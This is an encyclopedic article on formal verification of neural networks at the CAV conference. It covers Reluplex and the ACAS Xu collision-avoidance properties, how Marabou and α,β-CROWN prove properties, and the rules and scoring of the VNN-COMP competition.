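# Neural network verification at CAV, the Computer Aided Verification conference

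## What is being verified, and how the subject came to CAV

Neural network verification is a branch of formal verification, the practice of mathematically proving that hardware or software meets a specification. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters so that the function gives good answers on a finite set of examples, in the hope that it will also give good answers on other inputs. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a stated property, and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in a given set or to find an input that violates it.

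Much of neural network verification developed around the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV), the leading conference on formal verification, which first met in Grenoble in 1989. A 2017 paper did the most to bring neural networks to CAV. It introduced a solver, Reluplex, and tested it on aircraft collision avoidance networks that researchers still use to test verifiers. CAV has since gained a yearly competition between verifiers and a workshop on the subject, which later became a symposium.

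### The verification question

Write $f$ for the network, $X$ for a set of inputs and $U$ for a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier has to decide whether there is an input

$$x \in X \quad \text{with} \quad f(x) \in U.$$

If an input violates the property, it is a counterexample and the verdict is SAT, for "satisfiable". If no input does, the verdict is UNSAT and the property holds. The labels come from logic and refer to the formula being checked, which describes the failure, so UNSAT is the good outcome.

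In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues describe the input set $X$ and the output set $U$ by linear inequalities. Many properties can be expressed this way, including local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input $x_0$ do not change its classification. For this property, $X$ contains every $x$ whose coordinates each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most some $\delta$, and $U$ contains the outputs that correspond to a different class.

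The networks in question use the ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces whatever is negative by zero:

$$V_i = \max(0,\; W_i V_{i-1} + B_i).$$

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero. Once we fix which side each neuron's input lies on, the whole network becomes a linear function, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But with $k$ neurons there are up to $2^k$ ways to fix the sides, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for $k = 300$.

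Can a clever method always avoid the enumeration? Probably not. Katz and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete. It belongs to the class NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. It is as hard as anything in NP because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list, each with three alternatives, comes out true. If $q_1, q_2, q_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

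$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 when at least one alternative is true and 0 when none is. Add up these values over $n$ clauses and ask whether the sum can reach $n$. A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would therefore do the same for 3-SAT and for every other problem in NP, and nobody knows how to do that. The result concerns the worst case, though. Particular networks and properties may be far easier, and practical verification depends on that.

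Running the network on many inputs is no substitute. A test that hits a counterexample settles the matter, but tests that all pass leave the rest of $X$ open, and three neurons are enough to see why. The function

$$\tfrac{1}{h}\bigl(\max(0, x-a) - 2\max(0, x-a-h) + \max(0, x-a-2h)\bigr)$$

is zero everywhere except between $a$ and $a+2h$, where it climbs to 1 and comes back down. However many points a tester has tried, some choice of $a$ and $h$ fits the spike between two of them.

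A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Many useful methods are sound but incomplete. They compute guaranteed but loose limits on the outputs. If those limits don't overlap $U$, the property holds; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

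Katz and colleagues prove that the rules of Reluplex are sound and complete. However, their program used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic on fractions is usually at least ten times slower. The program periodically checked how much rounding error had built up, but they say that these checks only increase confidence and do not guarantee soundness. The theorem therefore strictly covers the method, not the program. This matters less for a SAT verdict, because anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT verdict can't be confirmed so directly unless the verifier also writes a proof certificate, a record that a separate and simpler program can check.

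### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a system meant to succeed the collision-avoidance equipment now mandatory on large commercial aircraft. It uses the position and speed of an intruder to give its own aircraft, the "ownship", one of five recommendations: clear of conflict (carry on), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees. Its developers first stored the recommendations in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory. An array of 45 small neural networks replaces the table and takes up less than three megabytes.

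Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous recommendation and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of 45 networks is used, one for each combination of five recommendations and nine time values. The other five are the network's inputs: the distance $\rho$ to the intruder, the angle $\theta$ at which it lies, its heading $\psi$ relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in total across six hidden layers, and outputs a score for each of the five recommendations. The system chooses the recommendation with the lowest score.

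Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. The third one, in words: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. As inequalities, with distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input set $X$ is

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

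and the forbidden set $U$ contains every output in which the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four. The aircraft in this box are at most 550 metres apart and closing so fast that they would meet in under a second. Nobody needs a proof to know what the right advice is not. What needs proving is that the network never gives it anywhere in the box. The property applies to 42 of the networks. It leaves out three in which the previous recommendation was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for a minute or more.

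Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If 1.5 million random encounters all pass, the failure rate among encounters drawn the same way is very likely below about two in a million. How well that figure applies to real encounters depends on how closely the simulated ones match them. The inputs are also continuous, so tests cannot cover them all, and Katz and colleagues point out that such testing cannot show that faulty behaviour is absent.

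### What Reluplex proved

Before checking the ten properties, Katz and colleagues tested whether existing tools could already verify such networks. They used two of the networks and eight very simple problems, each to determine whether one output could reach a given value, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two of the four general SMT solvers (programs that decide whether logical formulas over numbers can be satisfied) solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It allows ReLU constraints to be violated temporarily during the search and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

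The ten properties were much harder. The table gives the outcome for each, with the time summed over the networks.

| Property | In words | Networks | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false | 23.0 |
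| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not best | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: "clear of conflict" is not best | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
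| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | false | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

That makes 171 questions. Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left 5 open, in a little over ten days of recorded computing time. The earlier verifiers that Katz and colleagues compare it with had handled networks of at most 20 hidden neurons.

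The two properties that failed did so for different reasons. Property 2 was false for 35 networks, which have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The researchers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault lay with the property. Property 8 failed because of a fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce, and the plan was to retrain it. Simulations had already found that disagreement, which suggests that the experiment's new contribution was the 130 proofs more than the bugs. The experiment also shows that a counterexample only establishes a mismatch between network and property, and a person still has to decide which of the two to change.

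Reluplex also tested local robustness at five arbitrary input points of one network, using five sizes of $\delta$. For one point, it found a misclassified neighbour at $\delta = 0.05$ and proved that there was none at $\delta = 0.025$. For another, it proved robustness at every size tried, but the time rose from 6 seconds at $\delta = 0.01$ to about four hours at $\delta = 0.1$. Larger input sets leave more neurons undecided between their two cases, so verification takes longer. A stronger property, global robustness, requires similar outputs for *every* pair of nearby inputs, not just around a chosen point. A verifier can check it by placing two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

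Eight years later the same test case takes minutes. The verification competition VNN-COMP runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the remaining six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. It allows 116 seconds per instance so that the whole set fits into six hours. The 2022 competition already used that limit, as Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. They took under two minutes each for property 6, which had taken Reluplex fifty hours, and property 7, which Reluplex had failed to settle.

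Some of that speed-up comes from hardware, since two of the three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor and the third on 64 virtual processor cores. The speed-up also doesn't carry over to networks in general. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the same competition has 138 million parameters. ACAS Xu remains a good first test for a verifier, but it no longer distinguishes between the best ones.

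### Networks at CAV

Neural network verification had appeared at CAV before 2017. In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella presented a method there for networks with smooth, S-shaped activation functions. They replaced each curve with straight pieces, passed the result to an ordinary SMT solver, and refined the pieces whenever the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network. The method worked on networks with up to about 20 hidden neurons.

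CAV 2017 included a second paper on networks, by Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues. They checked local robustness by replacing the infinite neighbourhood of an input with a finite set of points and working through the network layer by layer. Unlike Reluplex, their approach does not depend on the activation function. Katz and colleagues object that its UNSAT verdicts hold only if the finite set represents the neighbourhood faithfully. They have a competing method, but the same objection applies to testing.

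CAV gave its annual award in 2024 to Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian, Guy Katz and Mykel Kochenderfer for the Reluplex algorithm. The award is for fundamental contributions between five and twenty-five years old. According to the citation, Reluplex "successfully applied computer-aided verification techniques to real-world deep neural networks". Barrett and Dill had already shared the 2021 award for the foundations of SMT solving, the technology that Reluplex extends.

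By 2026 the subject had a regular place at CAV. *38th International Conference on Computer Aided Verification*, the announcement of that year's Lisbon meeting, lists machine learning among the new domains the conference wants to expand into. CAV's *Program* for the meeting has a session on machine learning, AI and verification with eight papers, including one on a new version of VNN-LIB, the language in which the competition writes its properties, and one on a method for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Katz gave an invited talk the next morning. Even so, this was one session in a programme mostly about hardware, software, automata and logic, and much of the specialised work takes place at the events around the conference.

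### The workshop, the symposium and the competition

The first of those events was FoMLAS, the Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems. It met beside CAV every year from 2018 to 2023, and lasted two days from 2022 onwards, according to *FoMLAS2023* (Amir, Isac and colleagues, 2023), the preface to its last proceedings. Guy Katz and Nina Narodytska, a researcher at VMware, chaired it in 2019 and were still among its organisers in 2023. Participants discussed how formal methods can make autonomous systems that use machine learning more predictable, explainable and accountable. One example, given in *2nd Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS 2019)* (Katz, 2019), is whether one can be sure that an autonomous car will never accelerate towards a pedestrian. The workshop was open to work in progress and to talks on papers already published elsewhere.

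In 2024 the International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) replaced FoMLAS. SAIV's *The 8th International Symposium on AI Verification* (2025), the call for papers for the following year, describes it as a merger of FoMLAS and another workshop, WOLVERINE. Some of the same people stayed involved, with Katz and Narodytska among the seven chairs of the first edition. The symposium publishes its papers in Springer's *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, as CAV does. It covers both formal methods applied to AI and AI applied to formal methods. Giacobbe and Lukina (2026), in *Preface*, count 28 submissions and 13 accepted papers for 2025. The 2026 volume, *AI Verification*, has 17 full papers from 34 submissions. Both volumes also contain four short papers on entries to the competition.

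The merger left SAIV with two numbering systems. The organisers count from the first FoMLAS workshop. There were six workshops from 2018 to 2023, so Katz (2024), in *Call for Papers*, lists the 2024 symposium as the seventh. The numbering in the published proceedings includes only meetings held under the new name, so the record of the 2024 volume by Avni, Giacobbe and colleagues (2024), in *Preface*, lists the same meeting as the first. The Lisbon meeting of July 2026 is therefore the ninth in its call for papers, SAIV's *The 9th International Symposium on AI Verification* (2026), and the third on the cover of its proceedings.

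VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has a separate origin. Its website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, traces it to a 2019 symposium on verifying neural networks, part of the spring series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The competition was first held in 2020 and has run every year since. Unlike the workshop and the symposium, it measures how tools perform, running them all on common problems with hardware of equal cost. Results in verification papers are otherwise hard to compare, because each paper tends to use its own networks, properties and machines. Kaulen and colleagues give two further aims, to bring researchers together and to help shape the direction of the field.

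The competition first ran alongside FoMLAS, where its organisers presented the fourth edition in an invited talk in 2023. SAIV has hosted it since 2024. The competition's general chairs for 2026 are Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. Teams take part remotely in the months before the SAIV meeting, as Wooding explains in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026), and the organisers finalise and present the results there.

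## How Marabou and α,β-CROWN prove a property

Marabou and α,β-CROWN represent two approaches to verification. Marabou grew out of Reluplex and searches for a counterexample case by case. α,β-CROWN computes a guaranteed lower limit on the output and splits the problem only if that limit is too low. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare them:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \tfrac12 \max(0, x+1) + \tfrac12, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

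The property is that $f(x) > -\tfrac14$ on the whole interval, so a counterexample is any $x$ in the interval with $f(x) \le -\tfrac14$. The first neuron is unstable, meaning that its input can be positive or negative within the input set. The second neuron always outputs $x+1$, because $x+1$ is never negative here, so $f(x) = \max(0,x) - x/2 = |x|/2$. Its minimum is 0, so the property holds. This example is easy to check by hand, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works for thousands of neurons.

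### Case splitting in Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex searches for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable within its limits. Its current values always satisfy the equations. While some variable is outside its limits, simplex moves it back and adjusts others to compensate. If no other variable has room to compensate, there is no solution.

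To include ReLUs, Katz and colleagues give each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The linear equations connect these variables to the neighbouring layers. The search handles the condition that the output equals $\max(0, \text{input})$ separately and may violate it temporarily.

In the example, let $v$ be the first neuron's output and $y$ the network's output. Reluplex has to find values with

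$$y = v - \tfrac{x}{2}, \quad -1 \le x \le 1, \quad v \ge 0, \quad y \le -\tfrac14, \quad v = \max(0, x).$$

Simplex can satisfy everything except the last condition, for instance with $x = \tfrac12$, $v = 0$ and $y = -\tfrac14$. This violates the ReLU, which requires $v = \tfrac12$. Setting $v = \tfrac12$ repairs it but raises $y$ to $\tfrac14$, above its limit, and lowering $y$ breaks the ReLU again. Repairs could go on forever, so the program counts them and splits a neuron into its two cases after five repairs. Five worked well in the researchers' experiments.

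If $x \ge 0$, then $v = x$ and $y = x/2$. If $x \le 0$, then $v = 0$ and $y = -x/2$. In both cases $y \ge 0$, so $y$ cannot be as low as $-\tfrac14$. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the verdict is UNSAT.

Reluplex can often avoid the split because it also derives tighter limits from the equations as it goes. Here $x = 2v - 2y$, and since $v \ge 0$ and $y \le -\tfrac14$, any counterexample must have $x \ge \tfrac12$. That makes the neuron active, so $y = x/2$, which contradicts $y \le -\tfrac14$. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons often fixed all the others in this way. Their proofs of property 1 for 41 networks took 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of cases. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it identifies which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once.

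The Reluplex group presented Marabou at CAV in 2019. It was a new implementation of the Reluplex procedure, with its own simplex engine and some reasoning about the network as a whole, and it handled the maximum function as well as ReLUs. Version 2.0 followed at CAV in 2024. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that a procedure called DeepSoI replaced Reluplex's repairs as the default. DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLUs are from being satisfied and tries to bring the total down to zero, whereas Reluplex fixed one broken ReLU at a time. If the total reaches zero, DeepSoI has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the neuron that has the largest effect on the total.

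Version 2.0 also runs a CROWN analysis, described below, each time the search reaches a new case, and passes the resulting limits back to the solver. Among the engineering changes, the solver now represents a split as a change to a variable's limits rather than as a new equation, which more than halved the running time of the simplex engine. Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 instances from four applications, using one processor core for each instance. They report that version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 instances and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

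### Bounding the output with CROWN

The second approach computes a lower bound on $f$ instead of looking for a counterexample. If that bound is above $-\tfrac14$, the property holds.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to do this. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 2, so

$$f(x) \ge 0 - \tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 = -\tfrac12.$$

The bound is correct but too low to prove the property. It combines a first output of 0, which requires $x \le 0$, with a second output of 2, which requires $x = 1$, so no single input produces both.

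CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), avoids some of this loss by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. It places straight lines above and below the activation function. For the unstable neuron, any line $\alpha x$ with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below $\max(0, x)$, so

$$f(x) \ge \alpha x - \tfrac{x}{2} = \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right)x \ge -\left|\alpha - \tfrac12\right|.$$

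Slopes 0 and 1 both give $-\tfrac12$, which is no better than interval arithmetic. Slope $\tfrac12$ gives 0, which proves the property and is also the exact minimum. α-CROWN finds such slopes automatically. It treats them as parameters and improves them by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this step and reported speed-ups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time.

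For a network with several layers, write $z_i = W_i V_{i-1} + B_i$ for the inputs of the neurons in layer $i$ and $V_i = \max(0, z_i)$ for their outputs, with $V_0 = x$. Suppose we already have limits $l \le z \le u$ for each neuron. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron simply outputs $z$, and if $u \le 0$, it outputs 0. An unstable neuron, with $l < 0 < u$, lies between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

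CROWN starts from the output, $f = W_L V_{L-1} + B_L$, and works backwards. It replaces each unstable neuron by its lower line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and by its upper line where the coefficient is negative, so that the result always stays below $f$. If $A_i$ is the row of coefficients on $V_i$, one step back is

$$A_{i-1} = A_i D_i W_i,$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_i$ holds the slopes of the chosen lines. Constants accumulate along the way. At the input, what remains is a linear function $a^\top x + c$ that lies below $f$ on all of $X$. If $X$ is a box that extends $\varepsilon$ in each direction from a point $x_0$, the minimum of that function is

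$$a^\top x_0 + c - \varepsilon \lVert a \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert a \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The limits $l$ and $u$ come from the same calculation, applied to each hidden neuron in turn.

### Branch and bound with β-CROWN

In larger networks, even the best slopes can leave the bound too low. Branch and bound then splits an unstable neuron into two cases and bounds each separately. It discards every case whose bound is high enough and splits the others on another unstable neuron. Once it has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each remaining case, so the process must end.

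It is difficult to make the bound take account of the split. The example shows this, although α-CROWN has already proved it. In the branch $x \le 0$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the network is exactly linear, with $f(x) = -x/2$. But the last step of CROWN minimises this over the original box $[-1, 1]$ and gets $-\tfrac12$ at $x = 1$, which is outside the branch. The bound is therefore still no better than the one from interval arithmetic.

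β-CROWN solves this with a multiplier. For any $\beta \ge 0$, the quantity $\beta x$ is at most zero throughout the branch, so adding it to $f$ can only lower the value there:

$$f(x) \ge -\tfrac{x}{2} + \beta x = \left(\beta - \tfrac12\right)x \ge -\left|\beta - \tfrac12\right|.$$

With $\beta = \tfrac12$ the bound rises from $-\tfrac12$ to 0. The old minimum was at $x = 1$, outside the branch, and the term $\beta x$ adds $\tfrac12$ there. The branch $x \ge 0$ works the same way, with $-\beta x$ in place of $\beta x$.

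In the general method, described by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, each split neuron gets a multiplier of its own, and the backward step becomes

$$A_{i-1} = \left(A_i D_i + \beta_i^\top S_i\right) W_i.$$

The diagonal matrix $S_i$ has $-1$ for a neuron in its positive case, $+1$ for one in its negative case and 0 for one that is not split. Over a whole branch this gives

$$\min_{x \in \text{branch}} f(x) \;\ge\; \max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \min_{x \in X}\; (a + P\beta)^\top x + q^\top \beta + c,$$

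where $P$ and $q$, like $a$ and $c$, follow from the weights, the limits and the slopes. With hidden-neuron limits held fixed, Wang and colleagues prove that the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the bound that a linear-programming solver would find. β-CROWN can even do better, because it can tune the hidden-neuron limits at the same time.

The multipliers also make the method complete, because they let it detect combinations of splits that contradict each other, which CROWN on its own can't do. Suppose a branch requires both $x \ge \tfrac12$ and $x \le 0$. With equal multipliers, the two extra terms are $\beta(\tfrac12 - x)$ and $\beta x$, which add up to $\beta/2$. Increasing $\beta$ therefore raises the bound past any threshold, and the verifier discards the empty branch.

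This method suits graphics processors because the backward step consists of matrix multiplications, which these chips do quickly, and the program can process thousands of branches together. Simplex is hard to run in parallel because each step depends on the one before. The optimisation can also stop early, since every slope between 0 and 1 and every non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound. In exact arithmetic, stopping early may leave the bound looser, but it will still be sound.

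Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with an older verifier that chose neurons by the same rule but computed bounds with a linear-programming solver. On 100 properties of a small image classifier, the older verifier took 2,368 seconds on average, examined about 1,000 branches and timed out on 36 properties. β-CROWN took 226 seconds, examined about 510,000 branches and timed out on 6. It did better because it could examine far more branches, spending less than half a millisecond on each, compared with roughly 2.3 seconds for the older verifier. The older verifier's figures come from other researchers' machines, so the ratio is only approximate, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a factor of several thousand.

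How much β-CROWN with branching improves on CROWN alone depends on the network. For one classifier of handwritten digits, CROWN alone proved local robustness for 1% of 200 test images, and β-CROWN with branching proved it for 70.5%. No method could exceed 76.5%, because attacks had already succeeded on the remaining images. For a larger network on a different set of images, CROWN alone proved robustness for 24.1% and β-CROWN with branching for 24.8%, the maximum possible.

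### Reducing the number of branches

Each split can double the number of branches, so later work has tried to make each branch easier to settle. One way is to add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that connect several neurons and rule out combinations the straight-line approximation would otherwise allow. Suppose the verifier has proved that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 2 both active. It can then add $s_1 + s_2 \le 1$ to every remaining branch, where $s_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active and 0 if it is inactive, so it doesn't need to prove this again. α,β-CROWN includes two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

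A second way is to shrink the input set. α,β-CROWN used to compute the limits on hidden neurons once, at the start, because recomputing them in every branch took too long. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use the linear inequalities that branching produces anyway to cut away parts of the input box. In the example, the split $x \le 0$ clips $[-1, 1]$ to $[-1, 0]$. On the smaller box $-x/2$ is never negative, and the branch needs no multiplier. For an inequality $a^\top x + c \le 0$ with $a_i > 0$, the new upper limit on coordinate $i$ is

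$$x_i \le \frac{1}{a_i}\Bigl(-c - \sum_{j \ne i} \min_{x \in X} a_j x_j\Bigr),$$

unless the old limit was already lower. When a split concerns a neuron deep in the network, the method uses that neuron's CROWN lines to turn the condition into an inequality on the input.

The output bound can also clip the box. In the example, CROWN with slope 1 gives $f(x) \ge x/2$, which proves the property only where $x > -\tfrac12$. Clipping that region away leaves $[-1, -\tfrac12]$, where the first neuron is inactive and $f(x) = -x/2 \ge \tfrac14$, so the proof is complete without a split.

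Zhou and colleagues also have a more thorough version of clipping, which uses the inequalities to tighten the limits of individual neurons directly. On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, it reduced the number of branches from 142 million to 5.3 million, though the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, it halved the number of branches but nearly doubled the time. Clipping saves time only if it takes less work than the branches it removes. The benefit was clearest on very hard problems. For one drone controller, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days without clipping, and finished in 22 hours with thorough clipping.

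BICCOS and clipping can work together. On a set of image-classification properties of which at most 29 could be true, β-CROWN proved 20. Adding clipping raised that to 22, adding BICCOS to 25, and adding both to 27.

### Why unstable neurons determine the cost

A stable neuron adds almost no work in either approach, because it has only one case and CROWN represents it exactly. An unstable neuron has two cases, and the straight lines only approximate it. With $m$ unstable neurons, there may be $2^m$ branches to examine. Only one of the two neurons in the example is unstable, so there are two branches instead of four.

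Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method that works on every network would mean that P equals NP. Most computer scientists doubt that, but the question is open.

NP-completeness does not show that exponential time is necessary, though. That stronger claim used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which Anthropic published the same month, also refutes it, with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. These results don't automatically speed up verification. Katz and colleagues' proof turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, and turning networks into formulas could make the formulas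 so large that the gain disappears. But nobody can now cite the hypothesis as a reason verifiers must take exponential time in the worst case.

### Comparing the two families

Marabou-style case splitting is the more flexible of the two. A user can state any linear relation between inputs, outputs and hidden neurons, and can join several copies of a network. One group looked for infinite loops in a robot's navigation by chaining together $k$ copies of the controller and requiring the last state to equal the first. They found loops where gradient-based search had found none. Marabou can also produce a proof certificate for an UNSAT verdict, but only in some modes.

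α,β-CROWN has the advantage in scale. In the results that Zhou and colleagues collected, the two are close on the small aircraft networks, with 134 properties proved by Marabou and 138 by α,β-CROWN. On two sets of larger image classifiers, Marabou proved none, while β-CROWN proved 119 and 135. Marabou 2.0 has no support for graphics processors, which accounts for at least part of the gap.

The families also had mostly different audiences. Reluplex and both versions of Marabou appeared at CAV, as did two other verifiers, nnenum and NNV, in 2020. CROWN and β-CROWN appeared at NeurIPS and α-CROWN at ICLR, both machine-learning conferences. But DeepPoly, whose analysis is so similar to CROWN's that Wu and colleagues list the two as one, appeared at POPL, a programming-languages conference.

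The methods have since moved closer together. Marabou runs CROWN's analysis inside its search. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN passes the exact problem to a mixed-integer solver, which does its own case splitting, according to the team's description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, combines the two methods from the start. Kaulen and colleagues write that it detects impossible cases using bounds and records failed combinations of splits using clause learning, a standard technique in SMT solvers.

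## VNN-COMP: rules, results and wrong verdicts

Thirteen verifiers competed in VNN-COMP 2026. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021, and a verifier written by an AI coding agent in two months came a close second. The competition has also shown that it can be hard to tell whether a verdict is correct.

### How an edition runs

Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams entering tools vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances and the extended track had six with 245. The cycle takes about five months, from a call in February to the results at SAIV in late July.

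VNN-COMP asks anyone proposing a benchmark for a script that generates its instances from a random seed. Teams can therefore prepare for the benchmark's networks and type of property, but they don't know the exact instances in advance. The exceptions are benchmarks whose instances never change, such as the one with 186 aircraft instances.

The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, or one with fewer cores and a graphics processor. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 ran on a machine with a graphics processor. A benchmark's time limits should total no more than six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 went over.

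### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

The networks are stored in ONNX, a format that most machine-learning software can export. The properties are written in VNN-LIB, a language modelled on the one SMT solvers use. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could describe only one network, with one input and one output. It also had no official grammar, so tools accepted slightly different variants of it.

Benchmark proposers worked around these limits by changing the networks. One benchmark compares the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller with a linear function of its input. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express this comparison, so the proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to such workarounds because the tools then verify a different file from the one that runs in practice.

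In version 2.0, a query first declares its networks and then lists the constraints. It can include several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values in hidden layers. One property that needs this is monotonicity, meaning that raising a certain input never lowers the output. It takes two copies of the network. Leaving out the version line and the limits on the inputs, the query looks like this:

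```
(declare-network low
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network high
  (equal-to low)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

SAT means that two inputs differ only in the first coordinate, and the one with the larger first coordinate gives the smaller output. The `equal-to` line lets a verifier apply limits from one copy to the other. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

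ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute, and it keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to whatever meaning a given version of ONNX has. They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent.

Every regular benchmark in 2026 came in both versions of the language. Four benchmarks came only in version 2.0. All four were in the extended track, and at most five tools scored on any of them. One of the four tested whether the aircraft networks are monotonic. All 50 of its properties were false, and four tools each found counterexamples to all 50.

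### Scoring

A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. A timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and speed within the time limit doesn't matter. If a tool is right with probability $p$, guessing pays only when

$$10p - 150(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{15}{16} \approx 94\%.$$

The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up each tool's scaled scores. A tool with negative points on a benchmark gets 0 for it.

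On the 60 instances of SoundnessBench, for example, α,β-CROWN returned 59 correct verdicts and one wrong one, which gives $590 - 150 = 440$ points. Vibecheck returned 53 correct verdicts and none wrong, which gives 530. Vibecheck therefore scored 100 and α,β-CROWN scored $100 \times 440/530 = 83.0$. If α,β-CROWN had returned "unknown" on the instance it got wrong, it would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 89.8.

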